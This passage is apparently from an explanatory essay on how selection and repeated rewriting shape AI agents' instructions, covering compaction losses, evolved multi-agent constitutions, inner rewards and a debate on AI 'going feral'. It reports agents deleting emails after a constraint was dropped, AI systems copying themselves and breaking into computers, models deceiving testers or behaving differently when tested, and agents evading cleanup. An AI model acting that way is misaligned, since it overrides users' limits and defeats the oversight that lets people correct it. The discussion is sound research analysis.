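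However, the errors were far from independent. About 80% of the damage came from occasional failures in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score in one pair of edits. If one copy in 20 loses 40% of its clauses and the rest lose none, the average loss is still 2%, but 95% of the copies are exact, so a twofold selective advantage is easily enough to preserve a 40-clause document. Clustered errors are therefore less dangerous for a population under selection, which still has intact versions to breed from, but more dangerous for a single agent that overwrites its only copy.

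*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the Darwin Gödel Machine team) reports such a failure. An agent used a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a language model rewrote all the agent's accumulated notes after every task. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without notes. The paper calls this context collapse. It is a single example, and in the paper's main comparison the same method still raised the average score from 42.4% to 51.9%.

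Their own system, ACE, stores its notes as numbered items. A language model proposes additions, and ordinary program code merges them into the list. The other items stay unchanged, as with the text diffs described earlier, so u in Eigen's formula is close to zero for them. ACE still removes items it classes as duplicates, so it could delete a distinct instruction by misclassifying it. It averaged 59.5% in the same comparison.

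Agents that work for hours also lose instructions through compaction, in which a model replaces a long session with a summary to free up space. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations and found that, on average, 17% were still present in the summary. At that rate, selection could keep a constraint only if agents with it left nearly six times as many copies as agents without it. In a separate test, an agent told not to act until instructed never deleted an email before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the constraint.

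The loss is so large partly because summaries focus on the task and its next steps rather than on constraints. Repeating the constraint and compacting a shorter conversation both helped. A small model that copied constraints from the user's messages into a separate list preserved over 90% of them. Such a list works only if the system adds it back after each compaction, and even then the agent may disobey the constraints.

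The size of the loss also depends on whether the instruction exists anywhere else. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found no method that consistently beat a model's ordinary summary of its own work, even when the system also saved the full text to disk. But it observes that in real sessions, much of the context is user instructions that exist nowhere else. An agent can reopen a program file that the summary left out, but it can't recover a spoken spending limit that nobody wrote down.

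### The direction of the changes

Experiments with long chains of rewrites show where a language model's habits take a text. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites, with six models and three kinds of instruction. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

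end = a + b × start

If b is between −1 and 1, repeated chains move every text toward the same value, a/(1 − b), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. For example, suppose a scale for caution runs from 0 to 1, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, so the attractor is 0.5. A very cautious text at 0.9 moves to 0.66 after one chain and 0.56 after two, while a reckless text at 0.1 moves to 0.34 and then 0.44.

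Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to near zero. Among the instructions, the pull was weakest when the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and strongest when it could continue the text freely. An agent asked to "improve" its guidelines has more freedom than one asked only to rephrase them, so its text should move faster. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and current models may have different attractors. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) similarly found that longer chains of translation distorted information more.

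In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested newer models on small programs for steering an agent around a grid. In each chain, a model changed a program 300 times in a row, and the researchers kept every valid change, so there was no selection. They counted the different program structures in each chain, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right. The median chain went through about 10. Chains in which a standard algorithm replaced random parts of the program went through about 143, so the small number wasn't due to a lack of possible programs. Many chains ended up alternating between the same few programs.

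The wording of the request had a large and unpredictable effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced an average of 1.7 structures per chain when asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications". Results also varied between models, from a single structure in at least one Claude Sonnet 4 chain to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on. People who build such a system could run the same test on their own model and prompt before adding selection.

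A consistent tendency of this kind belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, and it can override drift. Suppose the assistant's rule about reporting gifts has no effect on the score, and each round of rewriting removes it from 5% of the versions that have it and adds it to 1% of those that don't. In a large population, the model's rewriting habits then bring the share with the rule to one in six, whether it started in every version or in none. Under drift alone, a rule that every version has would never disappear.

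### Selection on noisy scores

Measuring fitness also introduces errors. Suppose 30 versions of the assistant's instructions are equally good, and each is rated by the average of two scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard deviation of the average is 0.03/√2, or about 0.021. The highest of 30 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The top-rated version therefore looks about 0.04 better than it is, which could be mistaken for a real improvement of four percentage points.

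| Versions compared | Winner's average overestimate with 2 scores each | With 8 scores each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.027 |

Scoring each version four times as often halves the error, while comparing more versions increases it. Usually some versions really are better than others. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, the top scorer among 30 versions, each scored twice, will appear to be about 0.06 above average, of which 0.03 is real. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes the bias.

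If the winning version isn't retested, a lucky score can block later progress. Suppose the winner keeps its recorded lead of 0.043, and any new version must beat that record. A new version that really is 0.02 better would beat it only about one time in seven. Scoring the old version again alongside the new one avoids this.

Noise also weakens selection against a clause that lowers the true score. Suppose half the versions contain "ask before irreversible actions", the clause lowers the true score by 0.016, and the versions compete in random pairs, with a copy of the winner replacing the loser. With two scores per version, those with the clause leave about 0.8 copies each and the others about 1.2, as in the earlier example. With eight scores per version, they leave about 0.64 and 1.36. Better measurement makes the search more efficient, but it also removes the clause faster if the score counts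 the drawbacks of asking and not the damage that asking prevents.

Extra scores don't help when the feedback is consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on a task of labeling figures in financial reports. When the system could see the correct answers after each attempt, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% because misleading lessons entered the notes. On a second financial task, which involved calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers.

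## Experiments that evolved the rules for groups of AI agents

When a group of agents shares one set of rules, the fitness of those rules depends on what happens when everyone follows them, which is hard to predict from the text. Two linked studies from 2026 evolved a written constitution for six agents. In the first, *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put the agents on a 6 × 6 grid. All six ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

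Three of the agents had to collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other three had to collect 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. Each agent saw only the squares around it. On each of 40 turns, it could take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing or sending a message. It could also try to rob another agent, with a 40% chance of success, or kill one, with a 25% chance. Every ten turns, a part of the program called the Overseer removed the agent that had deposited the least, so an agent could survive either by working harder or by getting rid of a rival.

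The score for a game was

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

with negative results counted as zero. P is productivity, the average completed share of the two projects. V is the share of the six agents still alive at the end, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. The Overseer always removes four agents, so V is at most one-third and S at most 0.6. A group whose members don't kill each other gets 0.1 for survival automatically, and the rest of its score is almost entirely productivity.

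### Searching on three islands

The search started from three rules that told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. It used three separate populations, or islands, of ten constitutions each. In each of 30 iterations, the program chose a parent constitution from each island, and a language model rewrote it using its score, productivity and conflict rate. The program then tested each new constitution in two games. Every five iterations, it copied the best two constitutions on each island to the next island. Separate islands can explore different strategies, and migration lets a good rule spread. Too much migration makes the search converge too soon, as it did in an early attempt with five islands and 50% migration.

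A method called MAP-Elites preserved more variety by sorting versions into cells by chosen features and keeping the best version in each cell. If one feature is the number of rules, a three-rule constitution can remain available as a parent even if a ten-rule one scores higher. Kumar and colleagues used the number of rules and the score as features, so low-scoring constitutions also had their own cells. The algorithm chose 30% of parents from the best versions, 60% with a probability that rose with their score, and 10% at random.

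Two runs with three islands reached best scores of 0.577 and 0.530, and three runs with a single island reached 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. In the worst run, the search got stuck on rules under which agents spent 65% of their actions communicating. The comparison is only weak evidence that using more islands helps, because three islands also produce three times as many children per iteration.

### The rules that evolved

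Kumar and colleagues compared the best evolved constitution with three others, each over ten games. The others were the sabotage rules, a constitution written by Claude Opus 4.5, and instructions for agents to be helpful, harmless and honest.

| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
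| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved rules had scored 0.577 in their two games during the search. Their average over ten games was lower, as one would expect after picking the highest of many noisy scores.

The evolved constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

1. Deposit a needed resource at once, without moving or gathering that turn.
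2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. Gather needed resources when you aren't carrying any.
4. Move toward the resource your team lacks most.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a location only if it has at least two needed resources.
7. Do not attack or steal unless someone attacked you in the same turn.

These rules specify an agent's next action, while an agent told to "be helpful" has to decide what counts as help. In one game under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, an agent carrying wood announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it.

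The search found its main improvements in this order:

| Iteration | Score | Productivity | Messages and gifts | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 2% | 7% | Sabotage rules |
| 1 | 0.104 | 9% | 44% | Gathering together |
| 4 | 0.147 | 9% | 29% | No aggression |
| 11 | 0.254 | 31% | 33% | More of the same strategy |
| 18 | 0.517 | 83% | 25% | Moving toward the scarcest resource |
| 23 | 0.577 | 95% | 0.4% | Depositing first |

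Most of the improvement didn't require the near-silence that Kumar and colleagues emphasize in the final groups. The score had already reached 0.517 when agents were still spending a quarter of their actions on messages and gifts.

They also conclude that cooperative norms "can be discovered rather than prescribed". The wording of the norms was discovered, but the score already rewarded productivity and penalized aggression. The last rule even includes the reason that avoiding conflict "protects score". The prompt for rewriting a constitution included questions about whether its rules were specific enough, whether their order was optimal and whether agents were wasting turns. The evolved rules are specific, strictly ordered and economical with turns, which may be due as much to the prompt as to selection.

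The comparison with Claude is also less even than it looks. The paper describes Claude as knowing the objective, but the prompt in its appendix explains the game without giving the score and states that there is "no explicit winner". Claude had one attempt and no feedback, while the search had about 180 games. The result shows that testing and revising rules helps, but not that evolution beats a capable designer who can also test and revise them.

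The productivity figures also don't match the paper's description of the simulation. The projects need 300 units, and according to the paper an agent gathers one unit per turn. But because one agent leaves every ten turns, the group has only 180 agent turns in total. The program must therefore move or count units differently from the description. The ranking of the constitutions can still be right if they were all tested with the same program.

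### Evolved rules against rules made by vote

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolution with self-government, using the same base model and scoring formula. Some groups had no constitution. Deliberating groups started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. Other groups played under a fixed constitution that an island search had produced beforehand. The study ran ten games per method in each of three environments.

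The gridworld was similar to the earlier one but lasted 80 turns. The Overseer had removed everyone by turn 60, so survival was always zero and the scores cannot be compared with 0.556. The evolved constitution had the same seven rules in almost the same words, so this was a second test of those rules and hardly an independent discovery.

In the public goods game, each of six players receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the players. With m = 1.5, each player earns 15 tokens if all contribute everything, and 10 if all keep everything. But if one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player earns 22.5 and the others earn 12.5 each. A player can also pay one token to take three from someone else. The game lasts 40 rounds, and the Overseer removes the poorest player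 every ten rounds.

In the trading game, agents with private stocks and goals swapped resources in pairs.

| Environment | No rules | Deliberation | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

Evolved rules beat deliberation by a wide margin in the first two environments. None of the differences in trading was significant, probably because a good trade depends on what the other agent privately wants, and a general rule can't supply that information.

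The setup of the public goods comparison favored evolution. Deliberating groups played the first ten rounds without rules and then voted without discussion, because the researchers had switched off the debate phase. The model that evolved the rules was instructed that full contribution was best for the group, and its first rule was to contribute all 10 tokens every round.

### When contributing destroys value

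Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier but kept the constitution that had evolved at m = 1.5. At m = 1.0, the pool returns what the players put in. At m = 0.75, it returns a quarter less, so the group does best if everyone keeps everything. The table shows earnings in tokens per remaining player per round, calculated from the paper's productivity figures.

| Multiplier | Measure | No rules | Deliberation | Evolved rules |
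|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Score | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.5 | Earnings | 9.5 | 11.3 | 14.8 |
| 1.0 | Score | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 1.0 | Earnings | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | Score | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| 0.75 | Earnings | 8.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

The evolved rules went from best to worst, but their score rose slightly because the paper's appendix defines productivity as the players' average wealth divided by what they would have if everyone always contributed everything. That denominator is 15 tokens a round at m = 1.5 and 7.5 at m = 0.75. A group that contributes everything therefore scores about 0.475 at every multiplier, so someone monitoring only the score would not see its real earnings halve.

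A company could make the same mistake with several purchasing assistants that share the rule "always combine your orders". The rule saves money while the supplier gives a bulk discount. If the discount ends, combining orders only causes delays, but the assistants would still get a perfect score if they were scored on the share of orders they combined.

Niranjani and colleagues say that the rules adopted by deliberating groups track the incentives, but their figures suggest a different explanation. When the multiplier m is 1.0, contributions can't change the group's total wealth, so every group should have earned 10 tokens per player per round. Groups without rules earned 8.7, and deliberating groups earned 9.7. At this multiplier, only punishment destroys wealth, and each token spent on it costs the group four. The shortfall corresponds to about 58 punishment tokens per game without rules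 and 11 with deliberation. The paper reports zero conflict in all these games, but its published scores include a deduction as large as this much punishment would cause.

The deductions at m = 0.75 imply that groups without rules contributed almost nothing, which was the right response. Deliberating groups still contributed about a third of their tokens and came out ahead because they punished less. These results clearly show that the evolved rules are brittle, but they give much weaker support to the claim that deliberating groups adapt their rules to the incentives.

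### Who proposes punishment

In 30 games, no deliberating group proposed a rule under which agents spend tokens to punish each other. The evolved constitution for the public goods game requires each player to spend one token a round punishing someone who contributed less than 10. Niranjani and colleagues argue that self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that punish their own members, a reluctance an outside optimizer doesn't have.

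The figure of 30 overstates the contrast, because paying to punish was possible only in the ten public goods games. In 29 of the 30 games, the groups did adopt penalties, such as automatic deductions for low contributions, but the program did not enforce them. The instructions given to the model that evolved the rules also described the punishment action.

Punishment may not explain the success of the evolved rules either. The wealth figures for the ten games at m = 1.0 allow for at most one punishment token in total, so agents seem to have just obeyed the rule to contribute. The threat of punishment could have helped, but the researchers did not test the constitution without it. Groups without rules punished often, and at m = 1.5 they earned less than they would have if everyone had kept everything. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found that costly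 punishment did not increase cooperation among language models, which tended to punish the wrong players.

Agents may propose harsher rules when the rules have real effects. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had groups of five agents manage a shared fishery and pass laws as program code, which the simulation enforced. Of 2,171 proposals, 16.9% would have expelled a member whom the preview named, but only 1.6% of those passed. Voters' reluctance depended on how the law was presented. In a separate test of one expulsion law, they approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the member and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen later. Expulsion isn't the same as paying to punish, but these results count against the idea that agents are generally unwilling to propose sanctions.

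### If the rules had kept evolving

The evolved constitution failed at m = 0.75 partly because the search had stopped. Niranjani and colleagues did not test what would have happened if it had continued, but the scoring formula gives some idea. Suppose agents obey their rules and keep all their tokens if no rule requires them to contribute.

| Rules in force at m = 0.75 | Earnings | Score |
|---|---|---|
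| Contribute everything and punish those who don't | 7.5 | 0.475 |
| Contribute everything | 7.5 | 0.475 |
| Punish those who don't contribute everything | 6 | about 0.385 |
| Neither | 10 | 0.600 |

Deleting both rules gives the highest possible score. But deleting only the contribution rule lowers the score, because everyone then punishes everyone else. A search that changes one rule at a time would have to remove the punishment rule first, which has no effect on the score, so the search might take a while. A language model could delete both in one edit, but its instructions still gave the multiplier as 1.5 and described full contribution as best for the group, so someone would probably have to correct them first.

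*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two competing factions' rules both kept evolving. One faction started with rules for cooperating and the other with rules for free-riding. After 30 generations, their scores had risen from 0.370 and 0.177, respectively, to about 0.78 each. The score rewarded use of the shared pool and penalized free-riding within a faction, so it favored changing the second faction's original strategy. The multiplier on contributions was fixed during each run and was never below 1.2, so this experiment doesn't show how the rules would change if contributing began to destroy value.

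Continued evolution can also undo earlier progress. In a gridworld version, the researchers scored one faction only on how badly the other did. With two games per candidate, fitness peaked at 0.871 in generation 5 and fell to 0.508 by generation 30, as the language model gradually added productive rules that the score didn't reward. With five games per candidate, fitness ended at 0.825. These are single runs, but they suggest that evolving rules for an unusual goal requires scores accurate enough to counter the model's tendency to add more typical rules.

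All three constitution studies used GPT-OSS-120B for the agents, and the first two also used it to write the rules. Agents running on a different model might follow the same constitutions less reliably. The worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose what counted as success. Kumar, Saito and colleagues found that their evolved rules stayed ahead under 27 combinations of weights for productivity, survival and conflict. But they only rescored existing constitutions, and a search that used other weights from the start could have produced different rules.

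An older experiment shows how much that choice can matter. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) simulated agents that decide whether to ring a phone or keep it silent. Each agent had its own if-then rules, much like those in Holland's classifier systems, and a genetic algorithm kept changing them while the agent ran. When agents counted only their own payoff, they came to ring for urgent calls and ignore casual calls from strangers. When they gave everyone's payoff equal weight and could explain their decisions to each other, a rule to ring for every call spread among them.

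## Goals shaped by survival alone

In the experiments described so far, people chose what counted as success. When selection depends only on survival, an agent's fitness is the number of copies it leaves, although nothing in the system has to calculate that number and no agent has to aim for it. The agent aims instead for an inner goal, such as a line in its prompt, or an inner reward, a number it computes for itself and learns from. The inner goal can be very different from fitness.

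Some of the self-funding, self-copying purchasing agents imagined earlier might inherit the goal of saving clients money, and others the goal of getting good reviews. If good reviews bring more repeat business than savings do, the review-seekers will leave more copies and become common, though neither goal involves copying. If fake reviews later become cheap, the review-seekers will probably buy them, even if this eventually ruins their business, because their goal is to get good reviews, not to survive.

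### An inherited sense of what is good

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated creatures moved around a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. No formula scored the creatures. A creature died if it ran out of energy or a predator killed it, and it could reproduce once it had stored enough energy.

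Each creature had two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned the creature's surroundings and internal state into a number for how good its situation was. Its weights were inherited and stayed fixed for life, and Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe it as representing innate goals and desires. The action network chose which way to move. A creature inherited only the starting weights of this network, and learning then changed them. The learning signal at time t was

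r = E(t) − E(t − 1)

where E is the output of the evaluation network. If r was positive, the creature became more likely to make the same move in a similar situation, and if r was negative, less likely. For example, a creature might rate its situation at 0.5, step toward a plant and then rate it at 0.6, so it would learn to approach plants. A creature that had inherited a high rating for predators would learn just as readily to approach predators, and would soon be dead. Learning served whatever goals a creature was born with, and births and deaths changed those goals over generations. Children inherited their parents' genes, with mutations and sometimes crossover, but nothing that their parents had learned.

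Mitchell and Forrest report that populations with both evolution and learning survived longest. Populations with learning alone lasted nearly as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman published no code or statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 4,000 trials of each version and stopped every trial at 2,000 steps.

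| How the creatures adapt | Average survival of the population, in steps | Populations still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | 3.3% |
| Neither (random movement) | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The ranking in the rebuilt world matched the original, but evolution added only 6% to the survival of creatures that could learn, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. This may be because the trials were too short for selection to have much effect. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* reports that successful individuals in the original world lived for 25,000 steps, more than ten times as long as a whole trial in the new one. The design of the action network mattered more than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both neural networks with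 short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations with learning alone lasted 1,149 steps, longer than neural populations with both learning and evolution.

Early in a run, the genes that made creatures rate nearby food as good were almost the same throughout the population, while the genes for inborn movements varied. Later the pattern reversed. By then the creatures were born with a tendency to approach food, so they no longer had to learn it, and the genes for this goal began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn a behavior keeps a population alive until mutations make the behavior inborn. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analyzed the effect or measured its strength.

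Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They attributed this partly to an effect they called shielding. One trait shields another from selection by doing the same job. If a creature is born approaching food, a faulty evaluation network does it little harm at first, and random drift can change the goal without visibly changing the behavior. The fault matters when a creature has to learn something new, because it then learns from the faulty goal. It could also unlearn the useful behavior it was born with, and selection does little to prevent this if most creatures have reproduced by then.

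The purchasing agents could decay in the same way if each one inherits a working buying routine and a checklist for judging its own purchases. Errors in the checklist would do no harm until the suppliers changed their terms and the agents had to use it to revise the routine.

Kelly also reports that Ackley edited the genes of well-adapted creatures by hand so that they could use resources they had been ignoring. The edited creatures did better individually than any before them, but their populations stayed small, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This is an anecdote from a conference talk, without supporting figures, but it suggests that the best goal for one agent may not be the best for a population that shares it.

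### Why the best reward differs from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started with a measure of fitness and searched for the inner reward that would lead a learning agent to the highest fitness. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r with the largest E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent's whole life when it learns from the reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is an average over many lives and environments. The search found rewards that produced higher average fitness than the obvious choice of making r equal to F, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises.

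In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes. Its fitness was the number of times it ate, as a stand-in for offspring. Opening a box exposed the food only briefly, so the agent had to eat at once. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating, so the agent practiced opening boxes while they were still empty, much as a young animal plays.

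To see why this helps, suppose food appears at step 500, learning to open boxes takes 200 steps, and a trained agent eats once every ten steps.

| Reward | Meals in a life of 1,000 steps | Meals in a life of 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| For eating only | 30 | 9,930 |
| For eating and opening boxes | 50 | 9,950 |

An agent rewarded only for eating has no reason to practice opening boxes before food arrives, so it misses 20 meals while it learns, however long it lives. That loss is large in a short life but trivial in a long one. The best inner reward therefore depends on the agent's limits as well as on what raises fitness. For example, an agent that could work out in advance that food was coming would not need a reward for opening boxes.

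Another reason for the difference is that a creature can't adjust its behavior according to how many grandchildren it will have, so it has to learn from something it can detect now. Singh and colleagues tested this in a world where fitness depended only on how often the agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The best reward function treated being hungry and thirsty as worse than just being hungry. Thirst had no direct effect on the agent's fitness, but rewarding it for drinking helped it learn a necessary step toward eating.

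These rewards work only while the world stays roughly the same. In a world where the boxes never contain food, an agent with the evolved reward would keep opening them instead of doing anything more useful. Even someone who knew exactly what had determined fitness would have trouble predicting this goal, because it also depends on how the agent learns, how long it lives and which environments its ancestors lived in.

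Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let simulated births and deaths shape the agents' rewards, instead of choosing a measure of fitness and searching through possible rewards themselves, as researchers had in earlier experiments. Agents had to maintain their energy to live longer and have more children. Each child inherited its parent's reward function with mutations and then learned from it. Starting from random reward functions, the population evolved positive rewards for food. Under the same selection pressure, however, rewards for movement evolved in opposite directions. Some populations evolved a slight dislike of moving, which saves energy, while others evolved a strong liking for it, even though this can make agents too active to find food efficiently.

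### Programs with no goal but many descendants

Survival can shape agents' behavior even if they have no inner reward. In the late 1980s, the physicist Steen Rasmussen let self-copying computer programs mutate, but most of the mutants were too unstable to study. The ecologist Thomas Ray solved this problem in a system called Tierra. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that Ray prevented programs from writing outside their own memory, which made it harder for them to overwrite each other. Tierra's programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time, and the only selection pressure was for fast copying.

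Shorter programs take less time to copy, so the programs became shorter. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, and some of its descendants had about 45. These descendants had lost their copying code and reproduced by running the code of longer neighboring programs, which made them parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that programs immune to the parasites later evolved, as did hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites and groups of programs that could copy themselves only by cooperating.

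Ray did not design any of this behavior, and none of the programs contained a goal or a reward. A few instructions that jump to the wrong address completely explain what a parasite does, without assuming that it "wants" its neighbor's code. Tierra is good evidence that selection for copying alone can produce exploitation without intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what a population of capable agents would do, because the programs could gain only memory and processor time and couldn't affect anything outside the simulation.

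Avida, a later system, gives each program its own virtual processor. Researchers can let copying speed alone determine which programs spread, or they can reward programs that carry out chosen calculations with extra processor time. With these rewards, the population evolves programs that do arithmetic and logic, which would otherwise only slow down their copying. The programs still copy themselves, but researchers have set part of their fitness. How much people control selection is also central to a dispute about whether today's AI systems are beginning to evolve.

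### Is AI domesticated?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition among companies already subjects AI to natural selection, which will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that selection produces such drives only under certain conditions. Companies and customers decide which AI systems continue, and they may well prefer docile and obedient ones, as people did when they domesticated dogs. Friederich and Boudry call this kind of selection domestication. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced and competed without human supervision.

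*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), draws a similar line but argues that AI is closer to crossing it. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. Tierra is a small ecosystem, while the systems in earlier sections that evolved prompts and constitutions had breeders. The paper argues that AI is acquiring everything evolution needs: copying, inheritance of changes, variation among the copies, and selection.

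They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, explains that AI systems can pass on what they have learned and change themselves by design instead of relying on chance mutations. A purchasing agent does both when it revises its prompt and copies the new version. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the PNAS paper adds that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and then find code for them. Ackley and Littman had tested the inheritance of learned improvements in a separate experiment with about a million simulated individuals. Kelly reports that this produced solutions to complicated problems that were almost twice as good as those from ordinary inheritance.

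Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of a commentary in PNAS, replies that AI is still domesticated. Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own program, as edging closer to an ecosystem because it also improves its ability to improve itself. Boudry points out that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which versions have descendants, and that none of the agents reproduces on its own. Boudry is right about this system, because an agent that can rewrite its editing tools still has a breeder if someone else decides which agents to copy.

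Models that anyone can download are a harder case. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify such models, so no one controls the whole process. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a later platform may select for models that keep users engaged or evade filters. Boudry compares this to crops and dog breeds, which thousands of people shaped without a central plan. Having many breeders with different tastes should also make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same selfish direction.

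But people can select for a trait without wanting it. If users return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, flattery spreads, even if most users would say they prefer honesty. Boudry groups this with the tobacco industry's addictive cigarettes, as harm caused by human motives rather than blind evolution. This seems a fair way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't make the result easier to predict. Such selection by many users still falls well short of creating a drive to reproduce.

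### Ability, testing and deception

Animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk yield or fur color, which have little to do with whether an animal can escape. Müller and colleagues argue that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what an AI system would need to escape human control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Boudry thinks a desire to dominate has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't come with intelligence.

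The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves, and better moves don't help it copy itself, whereas a coding agent can use its skill with servers and passwords to do so. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and others in which models broke into computers through security flaws and installed copies there. It acknowledges that evolution didn't produce this behavior. The experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, which is one of the conditions for an ecosystem, but they don't answer Boudry's point about motives. But a lineage in Tierra spread without any motives, and an agent that copies itself for some ordinary reason, such as finishing a task faster, could start a lineage too.

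The reply also argues that breeding can go wrong, because people can only test how a complex AI system behaves and may miss a rare catastrophic failure. If a model fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a thousand independent tests would miss the problem about 90% of the time, and a million uses would then produce about 100 disasters. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that such testing carries risks but notes that dog breeders also selected by behavior and appearance for millennia, without knowing about genetics. However, a company may be running millions of copies of a model it has misjudged, whereas a breeder's mistake involved only one dangerous dog.

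Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people and that this gives the systems leverage over humans. Boudry disagrees, replying that language models learned from human writing and produce deceptive text where the context calls for it, as they would produce a declaration of love in a romance. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but deceiving people doesn't affect a deployed model's future copies. Boudry adds that AI companies respond to deceptive behavior by training against it, so deception lowers a model's fitness.

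Training of this kind removes the deception that companies detect. It doesn't select against deception they miss, which may become more common if it helps a model pass its tests. Digital organisms have evolved to behave differently when tested. The PNAS exchange contains no data that would settle whether the same is happening with language models. To find out, researchers could compare successive versions of a model and check whether the ones that deceived their testers were more likely to be kept, and whether their successors inherited the behavior.

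### If agents did go feral

Both sides accept that an imperfect attempt to remove self-copying agents would select for the ones hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million agents are copying themselves across the internet, and 100 of them have an instruction that helps them avoid a cleanup. The cleanup deletes 99.9% of the ordinary agents and half of the resistant ones. The survivors double between cleanups.

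| Time | Ordinary agents | Resistant agents | Resistant share |
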